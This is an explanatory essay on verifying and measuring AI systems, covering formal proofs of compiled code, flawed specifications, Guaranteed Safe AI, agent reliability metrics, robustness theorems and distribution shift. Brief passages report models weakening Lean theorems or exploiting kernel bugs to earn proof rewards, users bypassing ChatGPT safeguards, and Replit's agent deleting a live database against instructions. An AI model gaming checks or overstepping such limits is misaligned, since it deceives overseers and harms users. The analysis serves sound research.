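The theorems depend on a mathematical model of the computer. The model assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built in, running on Linux and a RISC-V processor. RISC-V has a simple instruction set, which makes proofs easier, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, as Anthropic acknowledges. They also usually use a different version of the standard C library, loaded when the program starts. The proofs are good evidence about the source code, but they don't strictly cover the compiled programs on most people's machines.

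Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains how much harder the usual setting is. A routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the version that glibc, the common C library, chooses for a particular x86 processor. Even a trivial program runs this routine while starting up. Leip's team proved that whenever a small x86 program reaches its main part, it ends in a specified way. The theorem does not rule out a crash during start-up. It also assumes the exact processor of the team's test machine, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the process.

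#### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind applied the approach to Signal, a messaging protocol, and used a model of the ARM instruction set. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, divide the work into three stages:

1. An AI agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance, and people approve them.
2. A formal model of the processor defines what each machine instruction does.
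3. A team of AI agents searches for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms it against the approved specification.

The theorems cover the handshake, in which two phones agree on secret keys, and the later exchange of messages. They establish forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become secret again after keys are stolen. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

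The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), mentions only "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. That is about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but still a lot to review. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the work covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messaging, not all of Signal's library.

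In both projects, the trained model is no more reliable than before. The kernel rejects its mistakes, so they waste computing time. The remaining risk is an error in the checker, the specification or the model of the machine. Proof kernels can have bugs, and Keles reports that people discussing each new Lean proof now consider whether a language model has exploited one.

### A program that is proved and still wrong

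Like the sorting program that always returns an empty list, a program can meet an incomplete specification and still be wrong. Suppose a bank wants a program to move $x$ dollars from Alice's account to Bob's. Its engineers write two requirements: the total in the two accounts must stay the same, and neither balance may become negative. A model returns this program:

- If Bob has at least $x$ dollars, take $x$ from Bob and give it to Alice.
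- Otherwise, do nothing.

The program moves the money in the wrong direction, yet it meets the specification. If Alice starts with $a$ dollars and Bob with $b$, the total after a transfer of $x$ dollars is $(a+x)+(b-x)=a+b$. Bob's balance can't become negative, because the program first checks that $b\ge x$, and Alice's only grows. If Alice has 100 dollars, Bob has 50 and the transfer is 30, Alice ends up with 130 and Bob with 20. Lean would accept the proof, because the theorem is true.

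The engineers could add that Bob's balance must rise by $x$ whenever Alice has enough money. This would rule out the faulty program, but the specification still wouldn't require Alice's permission for the transfer. A checker can't report a missing requirement, because it compares the program only with the requirements it is given. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same problem with cryptographic protocols. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Reviewing a full protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean, but Succinct found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

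A specification can also be empty by accident. In an example Tolmach and Klaus take from the benchmark FaithformBench, a model received the false statement that if $3^x=5$ then $3^{x+2}=51$. The right value is $5\times9=45$. The model translated the statement into Lean but declared $x$ to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, and an impossible assumption implies anything, so the false statement became provable.

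This is a particular danger when the same model writes both the theorem and the proof. If training rewards the model for finishing proofs, weakening the theorem is an easy way to earn the reward. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Using another language model as a reviewer helps only partly. In a different study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that language models had written.

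#### When the model of the machine is wrong

Even with a perfect specification, a proof may not hold for the running program. Search programs often find the middle of a list by adding the first and last positions and halving the result. With ordinary whole numbers, it is easy to prove that the result lies between the two positions. But many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. There, adding 1.5 billion and 2 billion gives −794,967,296, so the calculated middle is a negative position that doesn't exist. Java's standard search routine contained this error for years.

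Proofs about compiled code avoid this mistake because the model of the processor includes the limited size of its numbers. They also don't depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and may have bugs of its own. If a language model instead translates a program into Lean and proves something about the translation, the proof may have little to do with the original. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading language models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems. The descriptions' grammar was nearly perfect, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the real code. In one case, Claude essentially reproduced the specification in a published paper instead of describing the program it was given.

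A careful announcement therefore lists the assumptions behind its proofs. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. According to the system's announcement, the proofs rely on the correctness of Lean's kernel, as most such work does. They also rely on the consistency of the system's memory, the correctness of certain lookup tables and the soundness of the mechanism that binds separately proved parts together. An error in any of these could let the system accept a false result despite the proofs.

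Keles suggests saying which properties of a program have been verified instead of calling it "formally verified software". Even seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, turned out to have bugs after years of expert review. A proof is a claim about every possible input, so one mistake in a trusted part can undermine all of it, whereas a bug report needs only one failing input that anyone can run. Proofs are still useful because, as long as their assumptions hold, testers no longer have to worry about the inputs the kernel has covered, and reviewers can concentrate on a much smaller text.

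### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
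- A verifier produces evidence that people can audit, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof for all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that becomes exact as the computation grows. A verifier might examine the AI itself, but proving properties of a neural network's internals is difficult. It might instead check each action the AI proposes, which doesn't require trusting the AI.

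A water tank gives a simple example. The level must never exceed 10 metres. Each minute, an AI chooses how much water to add, and a drain removes between 0.5 and 1 metre. If the current level is $h$, the checker allows an addition $u$ only if

$$h+u-0.5\le10$$

and otherwise adds nothing. The drain removes at least 0.5 metres, so a tank that starts below the limit stays below it, whatever the AI proposes. At a level of 9 metres, the checker allows at most 1.5. This proof covers every future minute, and it would hold even if the AI were trying to flood the building.

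But suppose leaves block the drain. The checker allows 1.5 metres, nothing flows out, and the level reaches 10.5. The proof is valid, but its assumption about the drain was false. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that formal guarantees are only as good as the model behind them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already called this perhaps the main difference from ordinary software. A program runs on a known type of machine, but a robot's designers only partly know its surroundings.

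Andrew Dickson developed the objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that proofs apply to symbols and that any model of the physical world is an approximation. Many of the threats people most want to exclude, such as an engineered virus, involve biology and human behaviour too complex to model accurately. Even a perfect model would need more detailed measurements of the present state of the world than anyone can make.

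Dalrymple and colleagues' framework offers a partial reply: make the world model cautious. If the model allows for the drain removing anywhere from 0 to 1 metre, the checker permits adding at most 1 metre of water at a level of 9, and a blocked drain no longer matters. This makes the system less useful, because the tank fills more slowly even when the drain works. A cautious model also helps only with dangers that somebody thought of. Rain falling into the tank and a faulty level sensor would each need another term in the model.

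They also allow several world models at once, weighted by how likely each is. This is more honest than a single model, but it doesn't cover a possibility that all of them leave out. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability of harm if the world behaves as the models allow, and $q$ the probability that it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{harm})\ \le\ \varepsilon+q$$

If a verifier proves that $\varepsilon$ is at most one in a billion, but the chance $q$ that the models omit something important is one in a thousand, the overall bound is only about one in a thousand. No proof within the models can reduce $q$. People have to estimate it from experience, with the same difficulties as estimating rare failures from a sample.

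Another reply is that engineers have never needed perfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. To show how little testing alone can guarantee, they point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The comparison with bridges is fair for a water tank, and perhaps for a factory robot, but it is much weaker for an AI that gives people advice, because engineers have no theory of human behaviour as reliable as their theory of steel.

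The proposal is most likely to work where the relevant part of the world is small or digital. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that existing methods couldn't give strong assurance about how the most capable general systems behave, although it recommended further research. The proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries are real progress on a narrower goal listed in the same document, verifying code that AI writes and the software that contains it, but they do little to help researchers model a hospital or an economy.

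### Questions without a checker

Many everyday questions have no checker. When the digit classifier returns 7 for a smudged scan, the answer is right if the writer meant a 7, but the pixels contain no proof of that. A program that could tell whether the answer was right would be a better digit classifier. It might catch some errors, but it would also need a guarantee.

A program can check a factual answer, such as a person's date of birth, by looking it up in a database, but the check then depends on the database being correct. A forecast can't be checked this way when it is made. Even the next day's weather doesn't show whether a 30% chance of rain was right, since both rain and dry weather are compatible with it.

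In other cases, people don't agree on what a correct answer is. Keles compares software to a car. An engine has a clear task, and so does a database, but there is no formula for a good seat or a good user interface. Someone can prove that every button on a screen responds to a click, but not that the screen is easy to use. There is no formula for a good summary, translation or piece of advice either. A checker can confirm that a summary has fewer than 200 words and that its quotations appear in the original, but not that it includes what matters most.

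For some precise questions, the evidence for an answer may be too long to check. Examples include whether a network's answer is stable and whether a chess move is the best available on a board of any size. Interactive proofs can make the verifier's work manageable for some of these questions, but the prover may still need an impractical amount of computation.

Many answers are only partly checkable by a program. If a medical assistant recommends a drug, a program can confirm that the dose follows from the patient's weight and the published formula, but it can't confirm the diagnosis from the patient's description of the symptoms.

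## Whether one metric can stand for correctness

Where no checker exists, people have to judge a model by measuring it. Most proposals so far rely on one main number, such as a certified radius, a failure probability or a coverage rate. Some researchers argue that no single number is enough and that developers should publish a profile of several measures. Others prefer a single number backed by a proof because it can be enforced, and they object that developers could game a profile. The two sides disagree most about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, because an agent can fail in many more ways than a digit classifier.

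### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents handle airline bookings. Agent A has a 90% chance of success each time it attempts any task, independent of its other attempts. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%. A test that runs each task once gives both agents a score of about 90%.

If eight customers make the same request, the chance that agent A handles it correctly every time is

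$$0.9^8\approx0.43$$

Agent B gets all eight attempts right for 90% of requests. Agent A would need a success rate of about 98.7% per attempt to match that. Agent B's operators can also find out which requests it gets wrong and send those to a person, whereas agent A could fail on any request.

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Agent A has a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%. A programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one cares about pass@8, but an airline needs a high pass^8. For this reason, Pan and colleagues recommend reporting pass^k.

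### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a full profile. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found four recurring concerns. They then turned these into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent behave the same way each time? | outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
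| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability: does its confidence show when it will fail? | calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety: how much harm do its failures do? | compliance with rules, severity of violations |

Outcome consistency separates the two booking agents. The tester runs each of $T$ tasks several times and records the share of successes $\hat p_t$ on each task $t$. Then

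$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With very many runs, agent A would score $0.8^2=0.64$ and agent B would score 1. With only five runs per task, agent A would average about 0.71, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 instead of 0. Using few runs therefore makes agents look more consistent than they are.

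Prompt robustness compares the agent's accuracy on reworded instructions, $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$, with its accuracy on the original wording, $\text{Acc}_0$:

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan", the score is 0.75.

For calibration, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. The tester sorts the $N$ results into groups with similar confidence. If group $b$ has $n_b$ results, an average confidence of $\bar c_b$ and a success rate of $\bar y_b$, then

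$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar y_b-\bar c_b|$$

An agent that is always 90% confident but succeeds only 55% of the time scores 0.65 for calibration. An agent that reports 70% confidence for every task and succeeds on 70% of them scores a perfect 1, although its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which results to check. Discrimination addresses this by measuring how often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination.

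Rabanser and colleagues also average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They leave safety out because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### Small gains over two years

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One set of tasks was GAIA, whose 165 questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the other, τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and changes a database of bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data.

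Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. They were also uneven across the dimensions:

- Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
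- Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but many were sensitive to rewording. The problem was worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can send an agent off on a different web search.
- Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench.

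Results on GAIA are good evidence for measuring calibration and discrimination separately. The newer models had become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not at predicting which tasks they would fail. Someone who saw only the calibration score would wrongly expect useful warnings about individual failures.

A profile of several metrics still depends on correct answer keys. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy and calibration were clearly better on these clean tasks than on the full set, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Wrong keys can lower measured accuracy and calibration without affecting consistency. Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks with 95% confidence, but the key wrongly marks ten of them as failures. Its measured accuracy is 80% and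 its calibration score is 0.85, when the true figures are 100% and 0.95. Its outcome consistency is still a perfect 1, because the key marks the same ten tasks wrong in every run.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow sample, and that they tried only one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) on each. With 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Safety violations were judged by a language model, which can make mistakes. The choice of metrics is also partly subjective. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but would not be very useful.

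They also answer the objection that a good enough model would automatically be reliable. A model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

### Whether the metrics agree

A profile would be unnecessary if its measures rose and fell together, because any one of them could then stand for the rest. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, tested this on more than 500 image classifiers. The classifiers identified animals in photographs, land use in satellite images, or cancer in images of tissue. Each received five scores:

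- accuracy on ordinary test images
- the share of that accuracy it kept on images from changed conditions, such as a different hospital
- the share it kept under adversarial attack
- calibration
- the ability to detect images unrelated to its task

The five scores were largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to one dataset. CSET, the Georgetown University policy research centre that funded the work, reports in its summary that almost every change to the training improved only one measure. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images improved performance under changed conditions but had no clear effect on calibration.

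Developers may be able to improve every measure by combining several techniques, since improving one measure didn't seem to damage the others. But if measured properties don't improve together, there is little reason to expect that unmeasured ones, including real-world performance, will improve with them. A longer profile only partly solves that problem.

Some techniques helped more broadly. In a plain-language summary with the same title, Corso (2023) names two: starting from a large model already trained on other data, and combining the answers of several different models. According to CSET, the first technique raised the combined score by over 10%, mostly by improving robustness, but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

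The independence also comes partly from how Corso and colleagues define robustness. In two of the three tasks, classifiers with higher accuracy on ordinary images also had higher accuracy under changed conditions. The robustness score divides the second accuracy by the first, which removes much of this connection. A classifier that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, while one that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, although it makes nearly twice as many mistakes after the change. Prompt robustness for agents has the same property. These ratios help in studying what causes accuracy to drop, but a buyer who wants correct answers also needs to know the accuracy itself.

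#### Attacks and natural disturbances

Even two measures of robustness can give conflicting results. A common measure for a single prediction is the distance from its input to the nearest adversarial example. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that this is not a valid measure of robustness to ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise. Their alternative resembles $\rho(x)$, the share of nearby inputs that receive a different answer, but weights each disturbance by how likely it is to occur in use.

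Suppose a classifier uses one measurement, and the noise in it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For the first input, the answer changes if the measurement rises by at least 1.5, but not if it falls. For the second, the answer changes if the measurement moves by at least 1.6 in either direction. The second input is more robust by distance to its nearest adversarial example, but noise changes its answer more often (11.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the first) because the measurement can cross a boundary in either direction.

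The direction of the noise also matters. If a classifier uses a precise thermometer and an unreliable humidity sensor, a boundary that is close in temperature may pose less risk than one further away in humidity. The distance to the nearest adversarial example doesn't account for this.

Scher and Trügler tested the idea on two small datasets, one of flower measurements and one of radar readings. They drew 10,000 disturbed copies of each test input. The two measures were correlated but ranked some inputs differently. The measures agreed best at one noise level, which depended on the classifier. In practice, the conditions of use determine the noise, so there is no reason to expect it to match that level.

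The sampling becomes impractical for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. Like $\rho(x)$, the measure gives no assurance against an attacker. But ranking predictions by their distance from an adversarial example can give a different order from ranking them by their risk in ordinary use.

### A no-go theorem about robustness

These experiments leave open whether a better definition of robustness could give one property that a trustworthy model must have. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a limit on any such definition. The theorem requires only four reasonable-looking properties, whatever "trustworthy" means. A model shows a behaviour "robustly" at an input if it also shows that behaviour on all relevantly similar inputs.

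- **Factivity:** if a model shows a behaviour robustly at an input, it shows the behaviour there.
- **Robustness:** whenever a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- **Countermodels:** if a model sometimes doesn't show a trustworthy behaviour, there is some input at which it robustly doesn't show it.
- **Moore-closure:** if a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the model's resistance to being tricked into it. The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "it is raining, but I don't know that it is."

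Take the behaviour "answers 7" in a digit classifier. Countermodels then requires some image, perhaps a clearly written 2, that the classifier doesn't read as a 7 even after small changes. Moore-closure requires that we can also trust the following statement about the classifier, where $\varphi$ stands for "answers 7" and $\Box$ for "robustly":

$$\psi=\varphi\ \text{ or }\ \Box(\text{not }\varphi)$$

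In words, the classifier either answers 7 or can't be tricked into answering 7 by a small change.

Hornischer proves that the four properties together make every trustworthy behaviour trivial. If the classifier answers 7 on any image similar to a given one, it must answer 7 on all of them. No boundary can then separate the 7s from similar images with other answers. The proof for this example goes as follows:

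1. Suppose that the classifier doesn't read some image as a 7 but does read a similar image as a 7. Then $\psi$ is false for the first image.
2. By Moore-closure, $\psi$ is trustworthy. By Countermodels, there must be an image $s$ for which $\psi$ is robustly false, which means that it is false for $s$ and for every image similar to $s$.
3. Wherever $\psi$ is false, the classifier doesn't answer 7. So it doesn't answer 7 on $s$ or on any similar image.
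4. But $\psi$ is false for $s$ itself, by Factivity. So the classifier must answer 7 on some image similar to $s$, which contradicts step 3.
5. An image that the classifier doesn't read as a 7 therefore has no similar image that it does read as a 7. By the Robustness property, an image that it reads as a 7 has no similar image with another answer. So there is no boundary.

Suppose, for example, that "similar" means within a fixed distance, and that we can turn a 2 into a 7 through a series of changes smaller than that distance, with a realistic image at every step. A classifier that is robust at every step can never change its answer, so it must give the 2 and the 7 the same label. Hornischer shows that this definition of similarity satisfies all four properties, so it makes trustworthy behaviour trivial. This isn't a problem if the classes are so far apart that no such series connects them,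 but many real tasks don't have such clear gaps.

One solution is to let the distance vary, so that each image only has to be robust within some radius of its own, however small. This allows boundaries but gives up Countermodels, and it is too weak to be useful. If a network's score changes continuously and the network answers "yes" whenever the score is above 0.9, every "yes" is robust in this sense, even if the radius is smaller than a computer can represent.

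Hornischer finds a third definition more promising. A behaviour counts as robust if the model shows it with high probability, say above 70%, on randomly chosen nearby inputs. This definition violates Factivity, because a behaviour can be likely on nearby inputs without occurring on the input itself. That alone doesn't avoid the theorem, which needs only a weaker form of Factivity. The definition does allow boundaries if we also give up Countermodels. Hornischer leaves open whether it is satisfactory.

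Countermodels is therefore the most natural property to give up. The theorem doesn't rule out certified accuracy, because the theorem is about a yes-or-no requirement on every realistic input, while certified accuracy allows some images to be near a boundary.

A classifier can also abstain near its boundaries. This creates a new boundary between "7" and "no answer", but crossing it is usually harmless.

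### The case for a single number

A single number is easier to enforce than several. A regulator can require a certified accuracy of 95% at a stated distance, rerun the certifier and reject any model that falls short. Aviation has one main target for catastrophic failures, and nobody can make up for missing it with a good score on something else.

An average of several measures does allow a high score on one to offset a low score on another. Corso and colleagues combine their five scores with weights meant to depend on the application, but they use equal weights in their own analysis. A classifier that scores 0.9 on everything then gets the same average as one that scores 1 on four measures and 0.5 under attack. They acknowledge that the average loses this detail.

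A nearly useless agent can even have a perfect profile. Suppose an agent solves one of the 26 airline tasks in the same way every time, however the customer words the request, and refuses the other 25. It reports 100% confidence in the task it solves and 0% in the rest. Its consistency, robustness and predictability scores are all 1, and it never breaks a rule, but its accuracy is 3.8%. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy and intend people to use them alongside it. They also warn that developers could game the metrics without fixing the underlying failures. Setting a minimum for accuracy and for each of the other measures would exclude this agent, but averaging the reliability scores would not.

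Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, give an example of a single number with a proof. If a classifier gives its top answer the probability $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$, the robustness of the prediction is

$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1}$$

If the classifier gives a slanted stroke a probability of 0.60 of being a 1 and 0.38 of being a 7, $r$ is 0.37. The proof concerns errors in these probabilities, not changes to the image. The answer stays the same as long as correcting the probabilities changes the relative odds of every pair of events by a factor of less than $0.60/0.38$, or about 1.58. If the true probabilities are that close to the classifier's, its answer is the best one available.

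The number is very easy to calculate, and in experiments, discarding the predictions with the lowest values raised accuracy on the rest. But nobody knows how close the classifier's probabilities are to the true ones. An overconfident classifier also gets high values for its mistakes, so Lassance and De Bock recommend checking its calibration and overall performance first, which means a user still needs more than one measure.

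The failure probability is the best candidate for a single metric because it directly measures how often answers are wrong. It can also cover much of what a profile measures if failure is defined broadly enough. For example, an airline could count a request as a failure if the agent makes a mistake or breaks a rule in any of eight attempts. Engineers could then use the profile to find out why the failure probability is too high.

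A single metric is reasonable for a narrow task such as reading postcodes, where people can say what a mistake is and collect a representative sample. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this doesn't yet work for agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter any website or instruction, so there is no fixed operational profile, and the software around it keeps changing. They see their metrics as a first step towards the formal definitions that other industries use, not as a permanent replacement. A single number for a general agent would therefore suggest more precision than anyone can justify.

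### Metrics in law and standards

An official definition of reliability can leave the choice of metric open. As CSET points out, NIST's risk management framework defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Someone still has to decide what "as required" means and turn it into specific measurements. According to CSET, the people who write standards for the European Union's AI Act face the same problem.

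CSET argues that a single technical specification or test for reliability would be a mistake, and that requirements should depend on which kinds of reliability matter for each use. This fits the evidence that scores on the different measures don't rise and fall together. The drawback is that a provider allowed to choose the metric can pick the most flattering one. A standard for a particular use, such as detecting tumours, could prevent this by setting the metrics and minimum scores in advance.

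### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would show which measures predict failures in real use. Researchers could measure many systems before deployment, record their failures afterwards and compare systems with similar accuracy. If consistency or prompt robustness helped predict which of these systems failed more often, a profile of several measures would be worth the extra work. If accuracy or a bound on failure probability predicted failures just as well, the other measures would be useful mainly for diagnosis.

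Rabanser and colleagues look back at three well-known incidents, including one where Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that tests of harm severity and prompt robustness could have exposed the weakness before release. This is plausible, but it is easy to find a metric that fits an incident after it has happened. A fair test would also count the systems that scored poorly but caused no trouble.

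Researchers doing such a study would need to know how much people used each system, since twenty failures is a rate of 2% in 1,000 tasks but 0.02% in 100,000. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI failures rarely include this, so nobody can turn them into rates. They call for registries that publish the number of deployed systems and their hours of work or tool calls. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison after developers had started to optimize for the metrics, because a measure that predicts failures today may stop doing so once developers need a good score to sell their systems.

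## Whether a guarantee survives changed conditions

Conditions change after developers test and release a model. Hospitals buy new scanners, cameras get dirty and customers start using new phrases. These changes cause distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Such ordinary changes can invalidate both a statistical guarantee, which assumes there is no distribution shift, and a worst-case certificate, which assumes that each input changes by no more than a stated distance.

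Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, argue that a robustness claim must specify which changes it covers and how large a drop in performance is tolerable. People disagree about whether anyone can specify the changes in advance. Some researchers design guarantees that allow for some shift in conditions. For large general-purpose models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends continued monitoring instead of one-time certification.

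### A tumour detector at a new hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts between training and test data that occur in practice. One of them, Camelyon17, tests whether a model can detect tumours in small image patches of lymph-node tissue. Standard models trained on patches from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from a different hospital, where guessing would score 50%.

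A bound calculated from test results would not have warned of the higher error rate at the new hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a first test set of 33,560 patches. If a model misreads 6.8% of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a failure probability of at most 7.5%, with 95% confidence. The error rate at the new hospital was 29.7%, about four times the bound. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to patches drawn from the same distribution as the sample. The bound is too low even for the original hospitals, because the patches came from just 30 slides and so weren't independent.

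Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves traces in the images. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) explains that models can use these traces as a shortcut. If most of the tumours in the training data came from a hospital with purplish slides, a model can learn to associate purple with cancer. The traces are easy to detect. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study of ten pathology models. For nine of them, the model's internal values were enough to identify which medical centre a slide came from with 93% to 99% accuracy.

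Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out others where accuracy barely changed, so not every shift is this harmful. Accuracy may also drop because the new site has harder cases. To separate this from the effect of the shift, the researchers recommend comparing the model with one trained partly on data from the new site. In a task of finding wheat heads in photographs, a model trained partly on the new fields scored 63.3% there and one trained only on other fields scored 49.6%, so the shift itself lowered the score by 13.7 points. The 93.2% for Camelyon17 was measured on data from the old hospitals, so it can't be used to separate the two effects.

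Newer models perform much better when the hospital changes. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, took eight large pretrained image models, fitted a simple classifier to each using patches from one hospital, and tested it on patches from another. This was repeated for all 20 ordered pairs of five hospitals. The average chance that the classifier scored a random tumour patch higher than a random healthy one ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, which was trained on pathology slides.

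These results are not directly comparable with the 70.3%, because the measure depends only on the order of the scores. If every patch from the new hospital scores too high, the order can still be perfect even though many healthy patches exceed the cutoff for a tumour. The improvement depended on the task staying the same. When Koyun applied classifiers to datasets where a positive case meant something else, such as a type of bowel polyp instead of a tumour, the measure dropped to about 0.5, no better than chance. Koyun still advises hospitals to validate a model on local data before clinical use.

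### A digit rotated by six degrees

Worst-case certificates don't assume how often each input occurs, but they depend on how the distance between inputs is measured. For example, if an image of a 1 is a white vertical bar 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, a reader would hardly notice a rotation of six degrees. But the rotation moves the bar's edges sideways by about one pixel at each end, turning some white pixels almost black and some black pixels almost white. The maximum distance between the two images, which is the largest change in any single pixel, is therefore almost 1, the highest possible value. The Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes across all 20 rows, is about 3.8.

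A certified radius of 1.58, one of the larger distances researchers use for MNIST, covers rotations of this bar only up to about 2.5 degrees. A radius of 0.3 covers less than half a degree. The certificate is still true after a larger rotation, but it doesn't cover the rotated digit. A radius of 3.8 would also cover changes that turn one digit into another.

Engineers could instead use a verifier to check all rotations up to six degrees. A proof would cover those rotations but not blur, shadow or a thicker pen. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem, because nobody has a formal description of them all.

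### Metrics for shift

Researchers therefore measure performance on selected kinds of shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and pixelation, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

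$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Dividing a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average over all 15. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On clean photographs, ResNet-50's error rate was 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so progress on clean images carried over only partly to corrupted ones.

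Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group of inputs the model handles worst:

$$\text{WGA}=\min_g\,P\big(N(X)=f(X)\ \big|\ X\text{ belongs to }g\big)$$

Worst-group accuracy gives a guarantee against one kind of shift. If every input belongs to one of the groups and only the groups' proportions change, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest. In WILDS, a standard model for detecting toxic comments was right 92.2% of the time on average but only 56.0% of the time for the worst demographic group. Training that focuses on the group with the highest loss raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. The same training didn't help with Camelyon17, where the new hospital wasn't one of the training groups.

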